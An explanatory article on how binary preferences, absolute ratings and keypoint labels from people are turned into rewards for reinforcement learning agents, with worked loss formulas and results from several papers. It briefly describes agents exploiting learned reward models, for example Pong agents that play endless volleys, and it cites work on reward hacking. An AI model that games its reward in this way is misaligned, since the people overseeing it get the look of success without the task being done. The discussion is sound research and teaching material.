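# Binary Preferences, Absolute Ratings and Keypoint Labels as Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning

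## What does each kind of feedback ask a person to do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. For a simulated walking robot, the state might be the angles and speeds of its joints, and the action a set of torques. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. In the standard set-up, the environment also supplies a reward after each action, a number that is high when things go well. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of the rewards, called the return. Many algorithms discount the return, so later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is used when nobody has a satisfactory reward to supply, and people judge the agent's behaviour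 instead.

Researchers use human feedback because rewards are hard to write by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function amounts to a clean table. A rough approximation is easy to write, but an agent will often maximise it without doing the job. Demonstrating the task does not solve the problem if the robot has many joints and a nonhuman body, but a person who could never control such a robot can still recognise when it is doing well. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, still call reward design a bottleneck and describe it as informal trial and error in which practitioners adjust the reward until the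 agent behaves acceptably.

In a driving simulation, agents learned about as well from lay people's choices between pairs of clips as from a carefully engineered reward. In *Uni-RLHF*, a platform and set of datasets for several kinds of human feedback, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) arrived at a reward with eight terms after a number of revisions. It gave 20 points for reaching the goal and 0.3 for each step in the right lane. It subtracted 40 for a collision, 6 for leaving the road or driving the wrong way, 1 for every lane change and 0.3 for every step that passed. Agents that learned from this reward succeeded in 70% of drives on average across three scenarios, and agents that learned from the choices succeeded in 71%. With three training runs per scenario, the one-point difference is not meaningful.

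### The loop

Christiano and colleagues train a neural network, the reward model, to supply the agent's reward, because the agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and a person could not watch and reward all of it. Software records the agent acting under its current policy and cuts short clips from the recordings for people to label. The reward model learns from the labels to give a number to each state and action, and the agent trains on those numbers as if the environment had supplied them. These steps all run at the same time, so people keep labelling new behaviour as the policy changes. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

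The loop can run just once. In most of their experiments, Yuan and colleagues use this offline version. They start with a fixed set of recorded behaviour, have people label a sample of it, fit a reward model, use the model to assign a reward to every step in the set, and train a policy on the result. In the online version, labelling and training go on together.

People label a segment, a short run of consecutive time steps shown as a video clip. Yuan and colleagues write it as $\sigma = \{s_k, \dots, s_{k+H-1}\}$, where $s$ is what the agent observes at a step and $H$ is the number of steps. Their clips run from 40 to 200 steps, or roughly two to four seconds. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, after finding that people compare short clips nearly as fast as single states and that labels on clips help considerably more.

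### Choosing between two clips

For a preference, the annotator watches two clips and decides whether the left or right one is "more helpful for achieving the goal of the agent", or whether they are equal. Yuan and colleagues supply rules for each task. The two-legged walker's goal, for example, is to move as far to the right as possible while using little energy. A robot that is slipping, hopping on one leg or about to fall ranks below one that walks normally, even if it has covered more ground. If both walk normally, the one that goes further is better. If neither does, the better clip is the one whose robot stays upright longer or gets further. Annotators may answer "equal" if the rules don't decide between the clips. For Atari video games, they also had to play the game for at least ten minutes before judging clips.

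Rules like these settle much of the judgment in advance, so the annotator mostly contributes perception, such as seeing that a robot is about to fall. This is useful because "about to fall" is awkward to write as a function of joint angles, even though it is easy to write in English.

Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a shorter guide to each task and a general instruction to pick the clip "in which better things happen". They also offered a fourth answer, "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data. Yuan and colleagues did not offer this option. Their annotators chose "equal" when they could not decide, so a confused annotator gave the same label as one who saw two equally good clips.

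People do not always choose the clip that a hand-written reward would favour. In a user study for the robotics paper *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers chose between clips with the left and right arrow keys, and the screen displayed each clip's return as a tiebreaker for doubtful pairs. In one kind of comparison, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return, because the higher-return clip looked clumsy or indirect. The sample is small, and the displayed returns may have swayed other answers. Still, one would hope to see this sort of disagreement if people are to add anything to the reward an engineer would have written.

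The stored label is a triple $(\sigma^0, \sigma^1, y)$, where $y$ is $(1,0)$ if the annotator preferred the first segment, $(0,1)$ if the second, and $(0.5,0.5)$ for a tie. A reward model then learns to reproduce people's binary choices by giving the preferred segments higher returns. One name for this step is preference-to-reward distillation. In machine learning, "distillation" more often means training a small network to copy a large one, but here the model copies human choices. Yuan and colleagues use the verb "distill" when describing a variant in which annotators compare two clips on one attribute at a time, such as speed or stride, and they liken the fitting in that variant to the fitting for ordinary comparisons.

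### Grading one clip

For a rating, the annotator watches a single clip and places it in one of $n$ ordered classes. Yuan and colleagues give bad, average and good as an example. They publish annotator instructions for comparisons and keypoints but not for ratings, so the details here come from the paper they took the format from, *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024). For that study, the researchers recruited 20 people and gave each 30 minutes to rate clips of one to two seconds, with a separate session for comparisons. One group rated a simulated cheetah that should run to the right as fast as possible. Another taught a one-legged hopping robot to do a backflip, which the simulator's own reward does not describe. None of the participants knew the simulations, so the researchers first showed them sample videos of desired and undesired behaviour.

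Those samples probably matter more to a rater than to someone who compares clips. Someone comparing two clips can judge each against the other, but a rater needs a separate standard, and "good" means little to a person who has no idea how well the robot could move. However, a rater can record that two clips are both bad even though one is better. White and colleagues point out that a person who only compares them has no way to say this.

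An absolute rating applies to a whole segment, whereas some older systems, such as TAMER (2009), collect approval or disapproval of particular actions as they happen. Yuan and colleagues avoid feedback on single states because they think it can make the agent greedy, presumably meaning that it would seek immediate approval rather than complete the task. The stored label is a pair $(\sigma, y)$, where $\sigma$ is the segment and $y$ is its class, a whole number from 0 (the lowest) to $n-1$. Ratings, like binary preferences, train a reward model, but with a different loss.

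### Marking the moments that matter

Keypoint labelling asks a person only to mark where in a clip the agent did something good or bad, which a preference or a rating leaves open. Yuan and colleagues explain the idea with a small grid world in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green circle. Most steps are just walking. The important moments are picking up the key and opening the door, and an agent that knew about them could avoid a lot of aimless exploration.

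The annotators were given clips from two simulated mazes, one medium and one large, where the agent has to reach a target and stay there. The annotator watches one clip and marks several frames, mainly "key movements, turns, and other dynamics", but may skip the clip if all of it seems unhelpful for completing the task. The general part of the instructions also lists the appearance of a person and a change of camera as possible keypoints. A maze video is unlikely to contain either, so this part was evidently meant for other kinds of video as well. The annotator decides how many frames count as "several" and how sharp a turn has to be to be marked.

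The stored label is the segment with a list of time steps, $y_{\text{key}} = \{t_1, \dots, t_n\}$, where $n$ is now the number of keypoints, not classes. The list does not rate the behaviour. The decision to skip comes closest to a rating, but the format does not record it. The labels are therefore used to train a keypoint predictor instead of a reward model. This network predicts the nearest important state from the current state, and the policy receives the prediction as an extra input. The prediction is a guidance signal that gives the agent a state to move towards but does not specify how much reaching it is worth.

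| Label | Clips watched | Judgement asked | Label stored | Model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Two | Is the left or the right one better, or are they equal? | Both segments, with $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0.5,0.5)$ | Reward model |
| Rating | One | Which class does it belong to, for example bad, average or good? | The segment, with a whole number from 0 to $n-1$ | Reward model |
| Keypoint label | One | Which frames matter? (Or skip the clip.) | The segment, with a list of time steps | Keypoint predictor, whose output goes to the policy |

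### Relative or absolute, two levels or many

Designing a feedback question involves two separate choices. The first is whether the person compares a clip with another clip or judges it on its own, which makes the label relative or absolute. The second is how many answers the person can choose from, so a preference is not necessarily coarser than a rating. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey that classifies feedback along nine dimensions, treats these choices separately and counts both a thumbs-up button and a choice between two clips as binary.

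Feedback can be relative or absolute, with two levels or more, and all four combinations exist. "Left or right?" is relative with two levels. "Good or bad?" is absolute with two levels, and White and colleagues expressly allow a rating scale with only those two classes. A scale from "very bad" to "very good" is absolute with five levels. Kharyal and colleagues describe scaled preferences, which are relative with more than two levels: a person compares two clips on a range from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B". The stored format for preferences can also represent degrees of preference, and Yuan and colleagues note that $(0.75, 0.25)$ could stand for a mild one. Their ordinary preferences are not strictly binary either, since "equal" is a third answer. In *RLHF-Blender*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) made the number of levels a setting, so an experimenter can switch the rating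 slider between two positions and a finer scale.

Two complaints about preferences are that each label carries little information and that raters can't use one to say that both clips are bad. More levels would help with the first complaint but not the second. Five-level ratings differ from left-or-right choices both in having more levels and in being absolute, so if an agent learns better from the ratings, either difference could be the reason. The raters in the user study by White and colleagues had only two classes, so its comparison with preferences mostly tests absolute against relative feedback.

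Keypoint labels do not fit on this grid because they do not evaluate anything. The 2024 survey by Metz and colleagues also classifies feedback by its intent, with ratings and preferences as evaluation and the naming of subgoals as description. Keypoint labels are closest to the naming of subgoals.

### How Uni-RLHF collected its labels

Yuan and colleagues put some work into checking that people followed the written instructions. They hired about 100 people aged 18 to 45, from a range of professions and with no experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. For each task, the researchers labelled five examples themselves and explained their reasoning in detail. They also mixed in a small set of clips for which they had expert labels, and discarded work that fell below a set accuracy on these clips. When they saw a recurring mistake, they rewrote the task description.

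They tested the procedure on one driving task, a left turn across an intersection. Experts labelled 300 segments. Crowdworkers then labelled 100 segments in each of five runs, under three conditions: the task description alone, the description plus worked examples, and both plus the filter. Accuracy rose with each addition, reaching 98% agreement with the experts.

That figure needs some care, because filtering out labels that disagree with experts raises agreement with experts almost by construction. The task also had rules in strict order of priority: reaching the finish line, then staying on the road without a collision, then driving faster, with "equal" permitted at this last step if the average speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second. The result is therefore good evidence that lay people can apply a clear rubric once someone has shown them how, but much weaker evidence about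 tasks where the rubric is vague, such as judging which of two robots moves more like a human.

It also doesn't extend to the other label formats. Yuan and colleagues ran their large-scale experiments only on preferences, which they chose for their wide applicability and low cost. Of the 30 datasets they list, 29 contain 2,000 ordinary comparisons each, and one contains comparisons by attribute. They used the keypoint labels in a small experiment in the two mazes. For ratings, they give a label format and a loss function but no experiment.

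## How do binary preferences become a reward function?

Before training, a reward model is a neural network with arbitrary outputs. Fitting it to people's choices requires a formula that turns predicted rewards into the probability that a person chooses one clip over the other. That probability can then be compared with the actual choice during training.

Christiano and colleagues took that formula from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Earlier researchers had trained agents from comparisons, but on small problems or with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with deep neural networks on Atari games and on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom.

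### From a choice to a loss

First, add up the model's predicted rewards over each segment:

$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)$$

Christiano and colleagues apply no discount here, which amounts to assuming that people don't care when in the clip something happens. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that a person prefers $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^0$:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^0)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^0))}}$$

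The probability depends only on the difference between the two returns. If they are equal, it is 0.5. A lead of 1 raises it to 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to 0.95. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

The cross-entropy loss measures how far this prediction is from the label. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose, and a tie counts half towards each answer:

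$$L = -\,y(0)\log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] \;-\; y(1)\log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0]$$

Training uses gradient descent, which changes the network's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The derivative of the loss with respect to a segment's return is the predicted probability of choosing that segment minus the label's entry for it. Corrections are therefore large for confident wrong predictions and almost zero for confident right ones.

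Suppose the model predicts a return of 3 for segment A and 2 for segment B, so the probability of choosing A is 0.73.

| The person's answer | Loss | Effect on the gap between the returns | Size of the push on each return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.31 | Widens | 0.27 |
| B is better | 1.31 | Narrows | 0.73 |
| They are equal | 0.81 | Narrows | 0.23 |

The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two returns are equal. The loss for an outright choice keeps falling as the gap between the returns widens in the right direction, so the rewards can keep growing unless other labels counteract this. Christiano and colleagues limit this growth by penalising large parameters, and they adjust the penalty so that the loss on held-out labels is 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss. Yuan and colleagues compress each step's reward into the range from −1 to 1.

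Annotators' mistakes can also produce large losses. If the model predicts that clip A's total reward is 10 higher than clip B's and an annotator picks B by mistake, the loss on that label is about 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. The model then gives each clip at least a 5% chance of being preferred, so the loss on a single label is never more than about 3.

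### The missing zero point

Adding 100 to both returns in the example gives 103 and 102. The difference is still 1, so the probability, the loss and the gradient don't change. Subtracting 100, which gives −97 and −98, doesn't change them either. If the segments are of equal length, adding the same amount to every step's reward also has no effect, because both returns then shift equally.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that pairwise data identify only differences in reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it to preferences is a logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features, and any constant term cancels.

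This is why a preference cannot record that both clips are bad, or that both are good. Comparing good clips with bad ones will place the good ones higher, but no number of comparisons can show where on the scale acceptable behaviour begins. The size of the gap between two clips on the scale does reflect how consistently people choose one over the other.

The missing zero point is often harmless. If every episode lasts the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. The constant matters a great deal if the agent can end an episode early, for instance by falling over. A large positive constant would then reward the agent simply for surviving, and a large negative one would reward it for falling over quickly. Christiano and colleagues removed all variable-length episodes from their experiments, though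 their stated reason was that an early ending leaks information about the task. They also normalized the predicted rewards to an average of zero, since the labels don't determine the zero point.

A numerical score contains everything a comparison does and also supplies the missing level, but Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, with 700 labels and five runs per task. A program, rather than a person, computed the labels from each task's known reward. In one condition it picked the segment with the higher return. In the other it gave the return itself, and the reward model learned to predict that number by minimising the squared error. Christiano and colleagues attribute the difference to returns varying a lot in scale, which makes them hard to predict directly. In the Atari games they had clipped the rewards, so little more than the sign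 was left to predict, and neither method was consistently better. Because the scores were exact and came from a program, the experiment shows which labels are easier to fit, but it doesn't test comparisons against human ratings.

### One label for up to 200 steps

In Yuan and colleagues' datasets, clips of walking robots last 200 steps, and a single label has to shape the rewards of all of them. Deciding which steps deserve credit or blame for an outcome is called temporal credit assignment. The Bradley-Terry loss does not help with this, because it adds up the predicted rewards in each clip, so its gradient pushes the reward of every step in a clip equally hard. If a robot walks well for 180 steps and then stumbles for 20, and the person prefers the other clip, the loss pushes down the predicted rewards for the walking as well as the stumble.

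Other labels can correct this. Walking also appears in clips that people prefer, so the increases and decreases in its predicted reward roughly cancel. Stumbles appear mostly in clips that people reject, so their predicted reward falls. But this only works if the labelled clips combine good and bad moments in enough different ways.

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that reward functions learned from preferences between segments often give unreliable values for single steps. The loss constrains only the sum of the predicted values over a segment, so many ways of dividing the same total among the steps fit a label equally well, yet the policy normally trains on single-step values. To measure the effect, they fitted a model to simulated preferences on ten robot-arm tasks and used it to train policies in two ways. One weighted each recorded action by its own predicted value,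 and the other by the total for its whole segment. With 500 preferences, policies trained on segment totals succeeded 78% of the time, against 63% to 67% for those trained on single-step values. The single-step method got sharply worse as segments grew from one step to about 16 and stayed poor after that.

The test somewhat favoured whole segments because the recordings came from four policies of different skill, so a segment tended to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step values to do better when quality varies a lot within a segment, which is presumably common in clips of 200 steps.

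*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that with shorter segments, each preference has to be divided among fewer steps. But shorter segments also give people less information to judge by. Christiano and colleagues found that longer segments were more helpful per segment but less helpful per frame, and that with very short segments people spent most of their time working out what was happening. The researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to segment length.

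### Learning which steps mattered

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, drop the assumption that every step counts equally in a person's judgment. Their model replaces the plain sum with a weighted one:

$$\sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ now depends on everything in the segment up to step $t$, not just on the current state and action. The model can therefore reward a double backflip, for example, where the number of rotations so far matters. The weight $w_t$ depends on the entire segment, including the steps after $t$.

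The network is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Its first layers turn each step, together with the steps before it, into a list of numbers. A final layer computes three things from each list: a query, a key and the reward $\hat r_t$. It multiplies the query of step $i$ with the keys of all the steps and converts the results into positive shares that sum to 1. The weight of step $t$ is the average share that it receives across all $H$ queries:

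$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \mathrm{softmax}\big(\{\langle q_i, k_{t'}\rangle\}_{t'=1}^{H}\big)_t$$

The model learns the weights and the rewards from the same cross-entropy loss, so nobody has to label the weights. If flipping over tends to decide people's choices, a larger weight on flips makes the predictions more accurate. In two example clips of a four-legged "ant" robot in a maze, the weights spiked when the ant turned towards the goal and when it flipped over.

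Kim and colleagues train the policy on $\hat r_t$ alone and discard $w_t$, so the weights help only indirectly, by improving the rewards during fitting. The comparison also still doesn't determine the reward's zero point. Because the weights sum to 1, adding a constant to every $\hat r_t$ adds that constant to both sides of the comparison and leaves the result unchanged.

Kim and colleagues labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs per dataset themselves and trained each agent eight times. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, the Preference Transformer averaged 84 on locomotion tasks, the same as the hand-written reward. A plain network, which takes one state and action at a time, averaged 62. In the ant mazes, the Preference Transformer scored 49, the plain network 20 and the hand-written reward 59. These differences were much smaller on Yuan and colleagues' bigger datasets.

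### Several attributes, one comparison

An overall judgment that one clip is better can hide a trade-off, such as when a robot runs faster but less naturally. In attribute feedback, a variant from Yuan and colleagues, annotators compare clips on each attribute separately. For a two-legged walker, the attributes were speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and "humanness". Annotators never say which clip is better overall, so the method has to infer this.

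The first step is to train a network to estimate how strongly a clip shows each attribute. The training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to each attribute separately, with the estimated strengths in place of returns. These strengths have no fixed zero point, so Yuan and colleagues rescale them to make the lowest value 0 and the highest 1. A clip with a speed of 1 is therefore as fast as the fastest clips, which may still be slow.

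The user then chooses a target strength for each attribute, and the method prefers whichever clip is closer to the target in straight-line distance. For example, the target might be 1.0 for speed and 0.5 for torso height. Clip A has strengths of 0.9 and 0.9, and clip B has 0.7 and 0.5. A is 0.41 from the target and B is 0.30, so the method prefers B, although A is faster. The method derives this binary comparison from several human comparisons, and no person makes it directly.

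Finally, a reward model trains on these computed labels with the usual loss. It takes the target as an extra input, so one model can serve many targets. Yuan and colleagues call this training step distilling. The term fits better here than for ordinary preferences because the reward model learns from another network's outputs, not directly from people's answers.

The resulting policy changed the walker's speed and torso height during a run as the researchers reset the target every 200 steps. They also produced three clips with low, medium and high targets for humanness and showed them, unlabelled, to five people. All five identified the most human-like clip, and four identified the least human-like. This is encouraging for an attribute nobody knows how to write as a formula, but the test used only three clips.

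### How well do the fitted rewards work?

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, and scored the agents on a hand-written reward they had not received. With 700 labels, the robots nearly matched agents trained on that reward. With 1,400 simulated labels, they did slightly better than those agents, perhaps because the reward model also gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. Human labels were between half as efficient and equally as efficient as simulated ones, except on one task where they were clearly better, apparently because the contractors had been told to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

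The Atari results were more mixed. Agents learned from 5,500 human comparisons in most games, but in *Q\*bert* they never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run. The clearest success was on a task with no existing reward, where a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

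Christiano and colleagues collected new labels throughout their agents' training. When they instead collected all the labels at the start, the reward model was not trained on behaviour that appeared later, and agents exploited this. In *Pong*, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless volleys.

Yuan and colleagues worked mostly with fixed recordings, so their agents could not wander off in quite this way. The table gives their scores with Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), an algorithm that learns a policy from recorded data. Each score is an average over three training runs with different seeds. The scale again runs from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert.

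| Tasks | Hand-written reward | Simulated labels, plain network | Simulated labels, transformer | Crowdsourced labels, plain network | Crowdsourced labels, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9 datasets) | 81.6 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| Ant mazes (6 datasets) | 57.2 | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 56.1 |
| Robot hand (9 datasets) | 59.4 | 53.5 | 55.4 | 49.3 | 54.1 |

The simulated labels come from the hand-written reward, so the drop from the first column to the simulated ones is the loss from replacing that reward with comparisons. Any further drop comes from using human labels. On locomotion, comparisons lowered the score by about 8 to 12 points, and human labels lowered it almost no further. In the mazes, neither change made much difference. For the robot hand, the plain network lost another 4 points with crowdsourced labels, but nearly all of that loss came from one dataset,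 where the score fell from 127 to 91, with a standard deviation of 62 across three seeds.

Of the three algorithms that Yuan and colleagues tried, IQL was also the least affected by replacing the hand-written reward with a learned one. The locomotion average for Conservative Q-Learning, another algorithm for recorded data, fell from 78 with the hand-written reward to 50 with crowdsourced labels and the plain network.

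The transformer, which Yuan and colleagues adapted from Kim and colleagues' code, has no clear advantage in the table. It helped with the two other algorithms, so its value seems to depend on the algorithm. The individual scores are also unstable. *DPR* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the IQL experiments on the same crowdsourced labels with five seeds. On one dataset of a hopping robot, the transformer scored 89, compared with the 23 that Yuan and colleagues had reported. In the repeat, the locomotion averages for the plain network and the transformer were nearly equal, at 73 and 71.

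Pang and colleagues then scored 79 with a seemingly cruder method. It labels every step of a preferred clip good and every step of the rejected clip bad, then trains a diffusion model (the kind of network behind many image generators) to distinguish them. They say it is unclear why this beats the Bradley-Terry approach. The higher score suggests that the loss in the locomotion results comes partly from the fitting method, not only from the labels.

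In driving, the near-tie between the hand-written reward and crowdsourced labels conceals large differences between scenarios:

| Scenario | Hand-written reward | Simulated labels | Crowdsourced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Left turn across an intersection | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Avoiding cars that cut in | 85% | 81% | 80% |
| Average success rate | 70% | 63% | 71% |

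Agents trained on people's labels did much better than agents trained on the hand-written reward in the left turn, but worse in cruising. In one left turn that Yuan and colleagues illustrate, the agent trained on the hand-written reward ran into the car ahead, while the agent trained on people's labels waited for it. The left-turn result looks fairly reliable, with standard deviations of about 3 points over three seeds, but three scenarios are too few to say when people's labels will work better.

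### When people do not follow the model

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each clip has a hidden score and that the difference in scores determines how often people choose one over the other. There is good evidence that summed reward is the wrong score. Kim and colleagues compared their own choices with labels computed from the task's reward and found high rates of disagreement. In the ant mazes, for example, the reward arrives only at the goal, so two clips that stop short of it earn the same reward, even though a person can see which ant is heading the right way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 study by Knox and colleagues in which people's choices followed regret (how far behaviour falls short of the best possible) more closely than summed reward.

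In response, Taranovic and colleagues use the same loss but interpret the fitted numbers as advantages rather than rewards. An advantage is how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average. This interpretation may better describe what people judge, but it still assumes that some hidden score explains their choices.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes the case where no such score exists. People still have some probability of preferring each option in a pair. With enough data, fitting finds the reward whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones. Closest means having the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions, averaged over pairs according to how often each appears in the data.

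The choice of which pairs to compare can change the reward even when people's preferences stay the same. Suppose people prefer clip A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three clips the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If A and B appear together ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last. It then predicts 67% for A over B, close to the actual 70%, but only 41% for B over C, which is also 70% in reality.

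More labels do not fully correct for preferences that don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues created artificial preferences, some that followed the model and some that did not, and designed them so that the same reward was closest to both kinds. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the fitted reward approached that target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed the model, but only to 6.6 points when they did not.

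They also warn that the model is a doubtful choice if somebody made the preferred option by editing the rejected one, as can happen with data for language models. It is a safe choice if the two options arise independently of each other. In principle a statistical test could check for dependence, but it may be hard to carry out with options as complicated as long texts.

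## How do absolute ratings become a reward function?

The Bradley-Terry loss compares the predicted returns of two clips, but a rating covers only one, so a loss for ratings has to compare that clip's predicted return with something else. Researchers have used the score itself, boundaries between the rating classes, and the returns of clips with other ratings. This choice determines how much of the rater's judgement the reward function learns.

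Learning from absolute judgements predates all of these losses. Knox and Stone's TAMER used approval and disapproval of single actions. White and colleagues note that agents in this tradition generally take the action with the highest predicted approval at that moment, which may not give the best policy in tasks such as controlling a robot's joints. With the newer losses, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm instead maximises the long-run sum of the fitted rewards.

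### Predicting the score

The most direct method treats the rating as a number to predict. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, use ratings from 1 to 10 and minimise the squared error between each rating $y$ and the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\sigma} \big(y(\sigma) - \hat R(\sigma)\big)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of rated clips. A 50-step clip with a rating of 7 has zero loss if its rewards add up to 7, or 0.14 per step on average. If they add up to 5, the loss is 4. As with preferences, the gradient of the loss pushes the reward of every step equally.

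Christiano and colleagues had trouble fitting exact returns in this way because the returns varied so much in scale. A range from 1 to 10 avoids that problem, but the loss treats the step from 1 to 2 as exactly as large an improvement as the step from 9 to 10, which most raters probably don't intend. The loss also penalizes any prediction above 10. If the model predicts 14 for a clip rated 10, the loss is 16 and pushes the prediction down, even though the rater could not have given a higher rating.

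Squared error fixes the zero point that preferences leave open, but where that point falls depends on how the researcher numbers the rating scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, even the worst clips have a positive return, so an agent that can end an episode early has a reason to keep going however badly it is doing. If the researcher numbered the same ten grades from −5 to 4, poor clips would have negative returns, and an agent that was doing badly would have a reason to stop, even though the rater's opinion was the same.

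### Sorting returns into classes

White and colleagues' rating-based RL divides the range of returns into one interval per rating class and trains the model to place each clip's return in the interval for its rating, rather than to predict a number.

First, the method adds up each clip's predicted rewards, with a discount for later steps. It then rescales the returns so that the lowest among the rated clips becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

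$$\tilde R(\sigma) = \frac{\hat R(\sigma) - \min_{\sigma'} \hat R(\sigma')}{\max_{\sigma'} \hat R(\sigma') - \min_{\sigma'} \hat R(\sigma')}$$

Next, it sets the boundaries between classes so that the number of clips in each interval matches the number that the person put in that class. Suppose someone calls three clips bad, two average and one good, and the six normalised returns are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. The first boundary goes halfway between the third and fourth returns, at 0.4, and the second goes halfway between the fifth and sixth, at 0.8. The clips in each interval may not be the ones that the person put in that class, because only the counts have to match. White and colleagues chose this rule because people use the classes in very different proportions, and a strict rater's boundaries should differ from a lenient rater's.

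The method then turns the normalised return into a probability for each class. Write $x$ for the normalised return, and $\bar R_i$ and $\bar R_{i+1}$ for the lower and upper boundaries of class $i$. Each class gets an exponent,

$$z_i = -k\,(x - \bar R_i)(x - \bar R_{i+1})$$

and its probability is its share of the total when the exponentials of all the classes are added up:

$$Q_\sigma(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_0} + e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_{n-1}}}$$

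The product of the two differences is negative when the return lies between the boundaries and positive when it lies outside them. The minus sign in front reverses the sign, so the class whose interval contains the return has the largest exponent. The constant $k$ sets how sharply the probabilities change.

Take three classes of equal width, with boundaries at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and a clip with a normalised return of 0.5. For the middle class the product is (1/6)(−1/6), or about −0.028. With $k = 30$, the value that White and colleagues use to illustrate the formula, the exponent is 0.83 and the exponential is 2.30. For each outer class the product is 0.083, the exponent is −2.5 and the exponential is 0.08. Dividing by the total of 2.47 gives 0.93 for "average" and 0.03 for each of the others. The same calculation for a few other returns gives:

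| Normalised return | Probability of "bad" | Probability of "average" | Probability of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Finally, the method computes the cross-entropy loss for the class the person chose. For the clip at 0.5, the loss is 0.07 if the person rated it average and 3.4 if they rated it bad or good.

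The formula is simpler than it looks. The squared return appears in every exponent and cancels, and the log-odds between two neighbouring classes come out as

$$\ln \frac{Q_\sigma(i+1)}{Q_\sigma(i)} = k\,(\bar R_{i+2} - \bar R_i)\,(\tilde R(\sigma) - \bar R_{i+1})$$

The last factor is the distance from the return to the boundary between the two classes, so a clip on the boundary is equally likely to be placed in either class. With only two classes, the probability of "good" is a logistic function of $k(\tilde R - \bar R_1)$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the boundary in place of the second clip's return, so the loss treats each good-or-bad rating as a comparison with an imaginary clip whose return is on the boundary.

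White and colleagues state that a class's probability is highest when the return is at the centre of its interval, which is roughly right for the middle classes but wrong for the lowest and highest. For those two, the log-odds keep moving in the same direction all the way to the ends of the return range. In the three-class example, "bad" has a probability of 0.97 at the centre of its interval and more than 0.99 at a return of 0. This is more sensible than the behaviour they describe, because a reward model should be able to make a terrible clip's return as low as possible.

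Implementers should not copy the loss from the ICLR version of Yuan and colleagues' paper, because the equation there omits the minus sign and the constant $k$. As printed, it gives the clip at 0.5 a probability of 0.31 for "average" and 0.35 for each of the other classes. Restoring $k = 30$ without the minus sign would lower the probability of "average" to 0.02. The missing sign also reverses the log-odds, so a high return makes a low rating more likely, and a model trained on the printed formula would learn to give bad clips high returns. This is presumably a misprint, and it does not affect the paper's results because the paper reports no experiments with ratings.

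### Choosing the constant and balancing the classes

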